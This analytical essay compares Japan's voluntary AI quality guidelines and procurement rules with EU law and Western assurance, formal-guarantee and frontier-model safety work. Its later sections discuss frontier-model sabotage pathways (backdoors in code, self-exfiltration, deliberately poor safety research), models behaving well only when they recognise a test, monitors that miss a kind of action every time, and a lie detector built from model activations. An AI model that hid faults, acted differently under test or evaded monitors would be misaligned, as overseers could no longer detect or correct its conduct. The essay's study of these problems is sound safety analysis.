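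| AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 (March 2026) | Nobody | Apparently suggests AIST's machine learning guideline | No direct consequence |
| Government procurement guideline (June 2026) | Ministries, and suppliers through their contracts | Definitions from QA4AI; optional methods from AIST | No stated penalty for ministries; a supplier may lose a bid or breach its contract |
| Data quality guidebook (May 2026) | Nobody | Appendix on AIST's guideline | No direct consequence |

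The AI Promotion Act mainly encourages AI research and use. It created a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give guidance or advice to the companies involved. It can't use the Act to fine a company or ban a product. Other laws still apply, such as those on privacy, copyright and product safety.

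The headquarters issued guidance under the Act on December 19, 2025, and the cabinet adopted the plan four days later. Under the guidance, the state has four main tasks: to lead by using AI itself, improve the public's understanding of AI, study how to govern it, and account for its own use. Neither the guidance nor the plan covers technical details such as how many snowy images a company's traffic-light recognizer needs.

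The AI Guidelines for Business are closer to daily practice. The communications ministry and METI merged their older guidelines into version 1.0 in April 2024 and have updated the guidelines every March since. According to slides from an October 2025 symposium at AIST (2025), the guidelines set out ten principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, with separate advice for developers, providers and users. The emphasis in the slides is on companies acting voluntarily.

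The appendix to version 1.2 describes example systems, among them agents, self-driving cars and warehouse robots. Another is a tool that reads job applications and advises recruiters. The company trains it on past applications and the decisions people made about them. The appendix also describes a real case in which a company's recruiting tool learned to prefer men because most applicants over the previous ten years had been men. The company eventually abandoned the tool.

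The ministries provide checklists but expect each company to adapt them. They say that companies don't have to do everything in the appendix, and warn that excessive precautions raise costs and reduce the benefits of AI. This is reasonable for a tool that predicts shop sales. For a recruiting tool, though, the company decides which precautions are excessive without input from rejected applicants.

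### A rule for ministries

The June 2026 procurement guideline has more force because the government is the buyer. The Digital Agency classifies the guideline, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), as one that ministries must follow when they buy or use generative AI. Most of it took effect on September 1, 2026. It excludes systems that handle secrets or sensitive security information. Local governments may use it as a reference. For agents and for systems that take in images, it sets rules on oversight and incidents but no detailed requirements.

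Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, who decides whether a planned use is high-risk. The officer considers how much harm an error could do, who will use the system, and whether an official checks the output. For example, a system that answers emails without an official reading the replies is high-risk. A search tool that helps registered users find suitable public services can be low-risk if the users can judge the results themselves.

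The officer must report likely high-risk projects to an advisory board, and the Japan AI Safety Institute takes part in that board. The board gives advice and can ask for more information, but the ministry makes the final decision. Ministries also report serious failures to the board so that the board can collect cases and warn others.

When a ministry buys a system, it chooses requirements from a checklist of 33. By default, 20 apply to every purchase, seven apply in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system, and six can earn a bidder extra points. Ministries may drop or add requirements to suit the risk. One of the 20 default requirements is that the supplier can declare that it understands and follows the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business, which are otherwise voluntary.

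The checklist is also the best evidence of how official rules use work from QA4AI and AIST. The Digital Agency takes its definitions of a large language model and of retrieval-augmented generation from QA4AI's April 2025 guideline, but it uses none of QA4AI's five axes or twelve evaluation items as requirements.

AIST's work appears in more places. The checklist credits AIST's generative AI guideline for sample measures under nine of the 33 requirements. For example, under the requirement to avoid dependence on one vendor, the Digital Agency repeats AIST's advice on structuring system prompts, which would make it easier for the ministry to switch models. Under the requirement on output quality, it suggests AIST's approach of testing combinations of prompt and model until the system meets the specification. The checklist also suggests consulting AIST's older machine learning guideline, a suggestion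 it attributes to the AI Guidelines for Business.

All these measures are optional examples, so a supplier can meet the quality requirement in another way, and the requirement sets no pass mark. A ministry buying an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, like the one used earlier to illustrate AIST's method, could demand a test showing 99% correct refusals, as in the AI Quality Management Initiative's example. It could also accept a document describing the supplier's test plan. Both would fit the checklist, but the ministry would learn much about the error rate only from the test.

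A second checklist, for contracts, shows why ministries may choose the easier option. The Digital Agency warns that suppliers often can't guarantee a fixed level of accuracy, because accuracy depends partly on the underlying model and its training data. In such cases, it suggests that the contract should cover the supplier's work to improve the system, not the result. If the assistant then gives wrong answers, a supplier that did the agreed work may not have breached the contract.

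### The Japan AI Safety Institute's guides

The procurement checklist relies more on the Safety Institute than on AIST. It cites the Institute's guide to evaluating AI safety in 13 requirements. According to the Institute's list of publications, the guide first came out in September 2024, and version 1.20 followed in July 2026. The Institute has also released an open-source evaluation tool (September 2025) and guides for healthcare (April 2026) and robotics (July 2026).

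The evaluation guide has ten headings: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality, and verifiability. The procurement checklist takes checks from the guide, many of which examine a finished system from outside. A tester checks robustness by repeating and rewording questions, much as in QA4AI's metamorphic tests. The tester checks for toxic output by asking for help with a crime and seeing whether the system refuses. Unlike AIST's older method, these outside checks work for a purchased model whose training data the ministry has never seen.

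The ten headings overlap with QA4AI's twelve items for language models, but these are standard topics in the field, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the Institute borrowed from QA4AI. The Institute also has foreign examples to draw on. It published two comparisons between the AI Guidelines for Business and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. It also runs joint tests with its foreign counterparts and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 (AISI Japan's *AISIの活動状況* lists both).

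AIST's influence on the data quality guidebook is easier to document. The guidebook covers eight stages of handling data, from planning to disposal, with questions for each. Its appendix on AIST's guideline describes where data fits among the internal qualities but doesn't turn AIST's levels into requirements. The planning questions include whether decision-makers understand the risks of poor data and whether the team has set a required quality level for each kind of data. They don't specify which level a dangerous product needs, which was the main purpose of AIST's safety levels. One of the guidebook's principles is "Accept that errors will occur, don't pursue perfection." AISI also warns that using the guidebook doesn't guarantee compliance with any law or standard.

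### Certifying a product that keeps changing

None of these guides lets an outside body certify that an AI product is good enough. AISI Japan set up a group on conformity assessment in 2025 to work on this. It lists three AIST staff among the group's members, alongside people from accreditation, certification and standards bodies. The group hasn't yet produced a scheme that could include AIST's methods.

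Certification usually assumes that a product will stay the same. An inspector can test one model of helmet and certify every helmet made to that design. If an inspector certified the leave assistant in April, the supplier could replace its language model in May and a clerk could upload new rules in June, so the certificate would no longer describe the system in use. AISI Japan concludes in its report on the group's first year that existing schemes can't keep up with such changes. An international framework, ISO/IEC 42007, is in preparation, but AISI expects it to leave many practical details open.

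Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, which Japan adopted as the national standard JIS Q 42001 in August 2025. An auditor might confirm that a supplier has a procedure for testing new versions of its AI assistant, but the certificate wouldn't show that the assistant passed those tests.

In fiscal 2025, the group studied existing schemes and used teamwork between people and machines as its test case. It chose this subject because an assessor would have to examine several things together: the organization, the AI system, the service, and how people work with the system (AISI Japan's *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開*). The choice is sensible because, in the pipe-wall example from the plant guideline, the safety level depended on whether an engineer would really question the model's predictions, and nobody can learn that by testing the model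 alone.

AISI Japan's roadmap schedules trials for fiscal 2026 and 2027. From fiscal 2026, the group planned to bring in certification bodies, test laboratories and the companies they would assess. A full system that other countries would recognize remains a long-term vision with no date.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep a written quality management system that covers design, testing, data, risks, monitoring after sale, the reporting of serious incidents, and who is responsible for each. Providers must also prepare technical documents, assess whether the AI system complies, and attach the CE mark. For many uses, they can do this assessment themselves. A provider that breaks these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

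For the recruiting tool, a company in Japan should consider whether its past decisions favored men, and it can use AIST's fairness requirements if it wants a method. In the EU, the tool's supplier will have to examine its data for bias, document what it did and show the documents to the authorities on request. A Japanese supplier selling in Europe will have the same duties.

Much of the evidence that AIST asks for, such as records of how the team chose and labeled its data, would help a company show that it complies with EU law. But a completed AIST assessment sheet has no special status in that law. A company that follows a European harmonized standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. AISI Japan (2026) points out that this link between law and standards is clear in Europe, whereas Japan's JIS mark is voluntary. AIST's methods would have legal weight in Europe only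 if they became part of a harmonized standard.

These duties aren't in force yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, July 2026, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). The duties mostly don't apply to cars, because cars have their own approval rules.

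### Two readings of the voluntary approach

Supporters of Japan's approach can point to its speed. AIST published its first guideline in June 2020, seven and a half years before the EU's duties for recruiting tools are due to apply. The ministries have revised the AI Guidelines for Business every year, and the version 1.2 appendix already covers agents that might order the wrong goods or delete files. The company engineers on AIST's committee help keep its requirements practical. The procurement guideline could produce useful evidence, because ministries must report serious failures and the advisory board can revise the rules in response.

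Comparing dates makes Japan look somewhat better than it should, because publishing advice is much easier than preparing an enforceable duty. The EU postponed its duties partly because the supporting standards weren't ready. Japan has avoided that problem by making very little depend on such standards. Its trials of conformity assessment run until March 2028, so Japan will probably still be testing its methods when the EU's duties for recruiting tools begin.

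Critics can argue that a voluntary system works best on companies that were already careful. A supplier with a weak product can skip the AIST guideline, or choose an easy level and assess itself. The business guidelines don't require suppliers to disclose this, so the government can't easily count how many companies use the guidelines or compare their failure rates with those of other companies. Without these figures, the claim that voluntary guidance works as well as regulation is untested. The EU's approach is also unproven, since its quality-management duties for high-risk AI don't apply to anyone yet.

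The voluntary approach looks strongest where somebody with power over the supplier checks the work. A refinery can refuse a vendor's model, a ministry can reject a bid, and a transport regulator can refuse to approve a car. Japanese guidance gives these checkers a better list of questions. Job applicants have no such power over the company that screens them, and usually can't see how its tool works. Even good advice gives them little protection if the company is free to ignore it.

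## How the Japanese work differs from Western AI safety work

In Europe and North America, "AI safety" covers several kinds of work, and the Japanese programs resemble some much more than others. Engineers in both regions have written product guidance very similar to Japan's.

Assurance engineers extend methods from aircraft and railways to products that contain machine learning. Their documents include AMLAS from the University of York, the American standard UL 4600 for automated vehicles, and an assessment catalog from the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Other researchers want mathematical guarantees for AI, as in the 2024 "guaranteed safe AI" proposal and Safeguarded AI, a program of the British research agency ARIA. A separate community studies whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, could cause a catastrophe.

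| | Japanese product guidelines | Western assurance engineering | Mathematical guarantees | Frontier model work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is assured | A component or product in one use | The same | An AI system's actions, within a mathematical model of its surroundings | A general-purpose model in all its uses |
| Harm feared | Injury, financial loss, unfair treatment | Much the same | Accidents in critical systems, loss of control over advanced AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
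| Who writes the specification | Developer and customer | Developer, from a safety analysis of the product | Experts, in a formal language | Mostly the model's developer |
| Evidence | Records of data, tests and decisions | A safety case | A proof, or a proved limit on a probability | Tests of abilities and behavior, monitoring records |
| Who checks | Mostly the parties themselves | Often assessors independent of the developers | Software checks the proof; people check its assumptions | Company staff, and outsiders whom the company admits |
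| What happens on failure | Redesign, or more conventional safeguards | Correct the product or the safety case | A simpler backup controller takes over | More safeguards, a delay or slower training, mostly as the company decides |

### Safety cases for products

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case for one learned component. Engineers already used safety cases in nuclear power, rail, aerospace and defense. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the method has six stages and comes with templates for the arguments. The stages run from setting the scope and writing safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment.

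An AMLAS team would start from what the whole warehouse cart must do. Suppose the cart moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5² / 2, or about 1.9 meters, to stop. The team would then turn "don't hit anyone" into "report every person by the time the cart is 2 meters away, in any lighting the warehouse has". It has to argue, with evidence for each claim, that its data, trained network and tests are good enough for that requirement.

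AIST's internal qualities cover nearly the same work as AMLAS. The two differ mainly in how developers know when they have done enough. AIST lists the work for each safety level, while an AMLAS team must persuade a reader that the evidence supports its claims. But a team can fill in AIST's sheet without connecting any entry to the accident it should prevent, or write a persuasive AMLAS argument from weak evidence.

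UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies safety cases to whole automated vehicles. It lists topics the safety case must cover but sets no pass mark, whereas JAMA gives carmakers a grid of traffic situations and a model driver to match. A maker that follows UL 4600 must also choose measurements that could refute its claims. If it claims its car detects pedestrians at 50 meters, for example, it should count late detections on the road. Too many would refute the claim even if the car had never hit anyone. AIST also requires monitoring, but an AIST record has no explicit claims that the measurements could refute.

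Fraunhofer's catalog, published in German in 2021, is probably the Western work closest to AIST's guideline. Assessors consider six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They rate the possible damage in each dimension as low, medium or high, and examine the dimension further unless the rating is low. They also weigh conflicts between dimensions. In May 2026, Yutaka Oiwa (大岩) said that AIST had been comparing documents on AI quality and safety from Japan, the United States and Europe, with Fraunhofer's treated as a separate group.

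The Japanese programs aren't very distinctive compared with Western work on safety cases. AIST's seven safety levels and JAMA's driver model are real differences, but an engineer could use them in an AMLAS or UL 4600 safety case.

### Guarantees for advanced AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The proof may show that a bad outcome is impossible or only that its probability is below some limit.

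The ERATO project's driving proofs already have a world model (the equations for cars moving along a lane), a specification (keeping the RSS distance) and a verifier (the team's program logic). ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million to develop similar methods for much larger systems, such as power grids, and wants AI to help experts write the models and find the proofs.

The reasons for wanting a proof differ. Hasuo's team wanted to win public acceptance for automated cars. Dalrymple and colleagues want a method that still works when an AI system is more capable than the people checking it. Proofs help a lot with that because a small, simple program can check them, so nobody has to trust the system that found them.

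The world model is the weak point in both cases. If the model is right, the failure rate is no higher than the certified limit. If it is wrong, the certificate promises nothing. The total chance of failure is therefore at most

P(the model is wrong) + P(failure, if the model is right).

Suppose a certificate for a power grid shows that the risk of failure is at most one in a million a year if the model of the grid is right, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The lowest total risk they can justify claiming is still about 1%, and a thousand times more proof effort would hardly change it. The RSS proofs have the same weakness, because they don't apply if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed.

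Specifications are also much harder to write outside engineering. "The cars never touch" and "the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz" can be written as short formulas, but nobody has a formula for "this advice to a government does no serious harm". Supporters can reply that AI is useful in many areas that do have formulas, and that AI systems are becoming good at writing and proving formal statements. That seems right, but general-purpose assistants, which people use for almost everything, would still have no guarantee.

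### Tests of frontier models

Researchers on frontier models study what a model can do, using dangerous-capability tests, and what it tends to do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

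Alignment research addresses the second question, whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A model that could sabotage a company's computers might have no tendency to do so, but tendencies are hard to test. In its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results.

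In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Companies also don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check. By her account, this field lacks a shared scale and an agreed list of work for each level, both of which AIST took from functional safety.

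### An AISL 1 cart beside Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2". One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access to an organization's systems uses that access in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including deliberately poor safety research, backdoors in code, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It rated this risk "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the previous report had rated it "very low".

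METR's staff reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

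The warehouse cart, with an attendant and no laser scanner, is at AISL 1. The table compares the two assessments.

| | The cart's camera component | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| What is assured | Detecting people in one warehouse | Mythos 5 and "Model 2", inside and outside Anthropic |
| Harm feared | A broken leg | A catastrophe by one of eight pathways |
| Who writes the specification | The supplier and the warehouse company | Anthropic |
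| Evidence | Test pictures for each condition, a stability certificate, records of decisions | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned training, alignment tests, monitoring |
| Who checks | The supplier and the buyer | METR, using only Anthropic's internal report |
| If the evidence is too weak | Add a scanner, restrict the cart's use or redesign it | Anthropic chooses the response |

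Both judgments depend on what the system is unable to do. The cart is only AISL 1 because it is too light to disable anyone permanently, and METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models had limited abilities. The supplier can weigh the cart, and it won't get heavier. However, METR's 38 tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and the next model will be more capable, so the best evidence for the "low" judgment will also be the first to go out of date.

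Anthropic's argument about monitoring is closer to the cart's laser scanner. For harm that the company could still reverse, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that some would happen where monitors can see them, and that the monitors would catch at least one. As an invented example, suppose that monitors cover 80% of a model's activity and notice 10% of the bad actions they cover. They would have an 8% chance of catching any one attempt but, if attempts are independent, about an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of catching at least one of 20. If the monitors always miss one kind of action, repeating it 20 times doesn't make it more likely to be caught. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

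AIST's method gives no way to detect whether a component behaves differently because someone is testing it. This hardly matters for a network that processes camera images, since it treats test images like any others. For a language model, it can invalidate the statistics. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 tests without a harmful action support a claim of at most 1% harmful actions. But if the model recognizes 95% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 15 show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and the testers don't know which 15 those are. Fifteen clean results are compatible with harmful actions in up to about 18% of the cases where the model suspects no test.

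Deliberate faults cause a similar problem. If the cart's supplier has a coding agent write part of the camera's image-processing software, the agent could hide a fault that appears only under one exact combination of the ten listed conditions. There are more than a million combinations, so 4,800 test pictures would have less than a 0.5% chance of including that one. Pairwise coverage is useful because ordinary failures usually depend on only a few conditions, but someone who wants to hide a fault can make it depend on many. Backdoors in code are one of Anthropic's eight pathways, and none of AIST's nine internal qualities is designed to find a backdoor that the developers' own tool has planted.

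The gaps in Anthropic's method are just as large. It has no list of operating conditions, so a reviewer can't look for missing combinations as one could with the cart. Many of its conclusions are in words rather than numbers. For example, it concludes that harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which no number of failures would clearly refute. A company also can't infer from a "low" rating whether an assistant built on the model will misquote the company's leave policy. The people at risk have no part in setting the target. Warehouse workers don't sign AIST's forms either, but their employer does, and it has legal duties toward them.

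### Outside review and its limits

METR's review was more independent than the self-assessments in the plant examples, but it was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing, and METR changed only wording and some details of method.

METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August version of the same argument, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

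Giving an evaluator more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR saw extensive confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as a refinery's neighbors have to trust an assessment form they can't see.

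Neither side has a strong rule for what happens when assurance fails. AIST's guideline is voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces campaigner Nathan Calvin's criticism that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in 2026 after a series of incidents. The slowdown was a more costly response than most product guidelines would lead to, but the companies chose it themselves.

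### Four explanations for the difference

The manufacturing explanation has the best evidence. People from more than ten companies have helped write AIST's guideline, and industry asked for it to be linked to SIL. Manufacturers also lend staff to AIST. Miyake (2025), in *AIセーフティ・AIマネジメントを取り巻く国際標準と世界情勢*, describes moving from software for network equipment to Sumitomo Electric, which seconded him to AIST to work on AI security. People with such careers would naturally treat a neural network as a part that has to meet a specification.

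Manufacturing can explain why Japan does so much work on product assurance. Germany also has large carmakers and machine builders, and Fraunhofer's work looks much like AIST's. But manufacturing doesn't explain why Japan has relatively little work on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

A shortage of frontier developers explains more of that gap. According to Oiwa, one of the main messages of AIST's 2025 guideline is to build quality outside the model, which is sensible advice for companies that can't change the model itself. Japanese institutes also have no domestic frontier company to study, whereas Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. Japan does have model developers, including the NII group that develops large language models and hosted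 Miyake's talk, but none at the frontier.

The United Kingdom is a partial counterexample. Miyake describes its AI Security Institute's research agenda, which includes work on models that hide their abilities and on tools for testing whether developers can control an agent that acts against their wishes. Most frontier developers are American, so the British government had to pay for expertise and negotiate access to their models. Japan could have done the same on a larger scale. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

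Contract practice clearly affects the form of the Japanese documents. AIST's sample division of work and the AI Quality Management Initiative's agreement sheets both assume a customer and a supplier. A frontier developer's risk report has no such customer. But no studies seem to compare Japanese and Western AI contracts, and companies everywhere buy software from suppliers. Contract practice could explain the agreement sheets without explaining anything else.

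In his July 2025 slides, 大岩 offers a cultural explanation, supported by examples but no data. He says Japan's polytheistic culture is relatively comfortable with humanlike machines, and cites Doraemon and Astro Boy, fictional robots that can be friends or enemies. He says Westerners tend to separate people sharply from machines and have long feared AI, as with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

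The available data don't support him very well. For a 2007 paper, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their attitudes toward robots. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample doesn't represent the seven countries. But if the cultural difference were large enough to shape national research programs, it should probably have appeared even in this sample.

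Even if 大岩 were right about attitudes, he would still have to show that they influenced what engineers do. AMLAS, UL 4600 and Fraunhofer's catalog come from the same Western culture as HAL 9000. He also says that ChatGPT made AI mysterious again, and he makes no exception for Japan.

His other complaints point to a professional difference. He thinks some people who predict the collapse of society by 2027 or 2030 confuse risk with fear and forecasting with science fiction, and he wants to return AI safety to "Science/Engineering". He thinks governments should lead the response to malicious users, while engineers and industry should prevent harm to well-meaning users by making better technology. Under this division, a model that deceives a well-meaning user is a defect for industry to fix. METR's work is motivated by the concern that the developer may be unable to find such a defect or may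 have reasons to play it down.

### Where the work overlaps

Some Japanese researchers work on questions from frontier AI safety. In November 2025, 妹尾 described a "lie detector" for language models, citing a paper by Kai Wang and colleagues. To build it, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to lie, and record the activations in one of its layers each time. They subtract one set of activations from the other, repeat this for many questions, and find the main direction that the differences share. If the activations for a new answer are far along that direction, the model may be lying.

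Suppose a layer had only two numbers. On one question they are (2, 1) for the honest answer and (5, 1.5) for the lie, and on another they are (1, 3) for the honest answer and (4, 2.5) for the lie. The first number is 3 higher for the lie both times, while the second rises once and falls once, so the first number is the signal. A new answer whose first number is 4.6 would look suspicious.

The method learns from lies that a model was told to tell, and a model that misleads people without being told to might not show the same pattern. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a Japanese company that rents a foreign model usually doesn't have. So the method would mostly help users of open-weight models or the foreign developers.

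In May 2026, AIST's 大岩 also presented an outlook on AI risks over the next five to ten years, with a 15-item research agenda. The agenda includes detecting and suppressing behavior outside a system's intended scope, having a system recognize when to defer a decision, and preparing for sudden changes in technology. AIST plans to discuss the outlook with risk researchers in Cambridge and Edinburgh, among others. Its current projects include a database of harmful molecules for AI used in the life sciences, which relates to a concern similar to the one about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's report. This work is mostly plans and prototypes so far.

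The outlook also covers large numbers of separate agents that interfere with one another. 妹尾 gives the example of a traveler's agent that reserves every suitable hotel with free cancellation, plans the trip and then cancels all but one. If 10,000 travelers each reserve 20 hotels this way, the hotels get 190,000 cancellations, although every agent did what its user wanted and broke no rule. Neither an AISL for one product nor Anthropic's eight pathways would reveal this problem.

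In 2025, safety institutes from several countries, including Japan and Singapore, went further and jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. If the testers spread 6,000 prompts evenly over the ten languages and five kinds of harm, each combination had 120 prompts, and even a perfect score would support only the claim that a model fails at most 2.5% of the time. The exercise was still useful to Japan, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Japanese. But it tested for harmful answers and couldn't show whether a model would sabotage its developer.

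Frontier developers have borrowed from product assurance. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low but not negligible. They published the argument with reviews by METR and an internal team, which makes it close to a safety case. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) had sorted such arguments by whether they rely on a model's inability to cause harm, on outside controls, on the model's trustworthiness or on the advice of other trusted AI systems. METR's agreement with the August report relied mostly on the models' inability to cause harm, which is also the basis for giving a cart a low safety level.

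Frontier developers lack the decades of failure records that rail and nuclear engineers had when they wrote their safety cases, but they could adopt UL 4600's practice of choosing measurements that would refute a claim. For instance, Anthropic could state what share of planted attacks its monitors must catch for its claim about detection to hold, and publish the result of each test. The August report has a section on tests of Anthropic's automated monitoring, so the company already has some of the numbers it would need.
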